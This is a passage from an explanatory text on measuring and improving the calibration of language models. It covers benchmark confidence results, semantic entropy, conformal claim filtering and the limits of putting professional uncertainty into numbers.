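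Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Changing this margin varies the difficulty without changing the subject, and US life tables give the true probability that each guess is right. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across all margins, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, close to the true chance of 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% when the true chance was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

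Models released in 2026 show the same dependence on difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would be calibrated and score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

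The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its better score shows that its stated confidence partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models typically stated 25% confidence on these but were right more often than that, so the questions contained unintended clues to the answers.

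The two best models look far worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. These are results from February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, computes the error from the models' stated confidence, squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging so that large gaps count more. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key. An investigation in 2025 suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. Even so, users can't assume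 that a calibration score from one set of questions will hold on a harder set. ChatGPT's average confidence of 62% on unsolved conjectures is an extreme case.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A third method ignores what the model states and checks whether it gives the same answer again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the *semantic entropy* is, in its simplest version,

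−(sum of p × ln p)

It is zero when all ten answers agree and 1.6 when they split evenly into five groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology, with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% by chance. Semantic entropy reached 79%, compared with 69% for entropy computed from the exact wording and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true.

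The grouping can go wrong, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. A more serious weakness is that a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times and get an entropy of zero, just as the networks in an ensemble can agree on a shared error. Semantic entropy also provides only a ranking, and turning a value of 0.5 into a probability of error requires comparing past values with checked answers.

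### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used conformal prediction to make that comparison for longer answers. Their method removes doubtful claims until the rest is probably all true:

1. Split each answer into separate claims, and score each claim by how often it reappears when the model answers again.
2. For every answer in a calibration set, have people check the claims, and find the lowest cut-off above which only true claims remain.
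3. Sort these cut-offs and take the k-th smallest, using the same rule for k as before.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off.

The earlier proof also works here, with the cut-off in place of the error. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least the target probability of containing no false claims.

About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed roughly a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about as much and removed a tenth of the claims.

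The researchers checked only 50 answers per task and calibrated on half of them at a time. Actual correctness therefore varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so with a target of 80%, it could easily be 70% in use. An answer also counts as correct if all of its text is deleted, so the guarantee does not cover whether the remaining text is useful.

Deleting claims one at a time can break a mathematical argument, because a true step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the steps it keeps are also coherent together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes the true dependencies between steps are known, which may not be the case in practice.

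### Uncertainty that resists a percentage

Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues argued in 2025 that numbers can't meaningfully express some professional uncertainty (summarised in Flynn 2025, *Beyond Quantification*). It is useful for a doctor to know that an infection has a 70% chance of being bacterial. But a doctor who suspects that a patient suffers abuse at home faces what Delacroix and colleagues call *hermeneutic* uncertainty, where several interpretations are legitimate and depend on culture, ethics and context. A medical system could be highly confident about the symptoms and miss this uncertainty entirely. Delacroix and colleagues want professions to decide collectively how such systems should express doubt, for example by suggesting open-ended questions instead of giving a diagnosis score.

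The doctor still has to decide whether to ask about abuse. Michael and colleagues note that committing to a course of action requires enough confidence in its consequences. Suppose, for example, that overlooking abuse does nine times as much harm as raising the subject needlessly. Asking is then the better choice whenever the probability of abuse is above 10%. A doctor who accepts that weighting and stays silent is acting as if the probability were lower, even if nobody has stated one.

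A decision therefore implies a probability, or at least a limit on one, but a machine may still be unable to supply a good one. Checking calibration requires known outcomes, and nobody may ever find out whether the suspicion was right. If the disagreement is over what counts as abuse, or how much harm a clumsy question does, there is no outcome to record even in principle, so no amount of data could test a stated probability of 70%.
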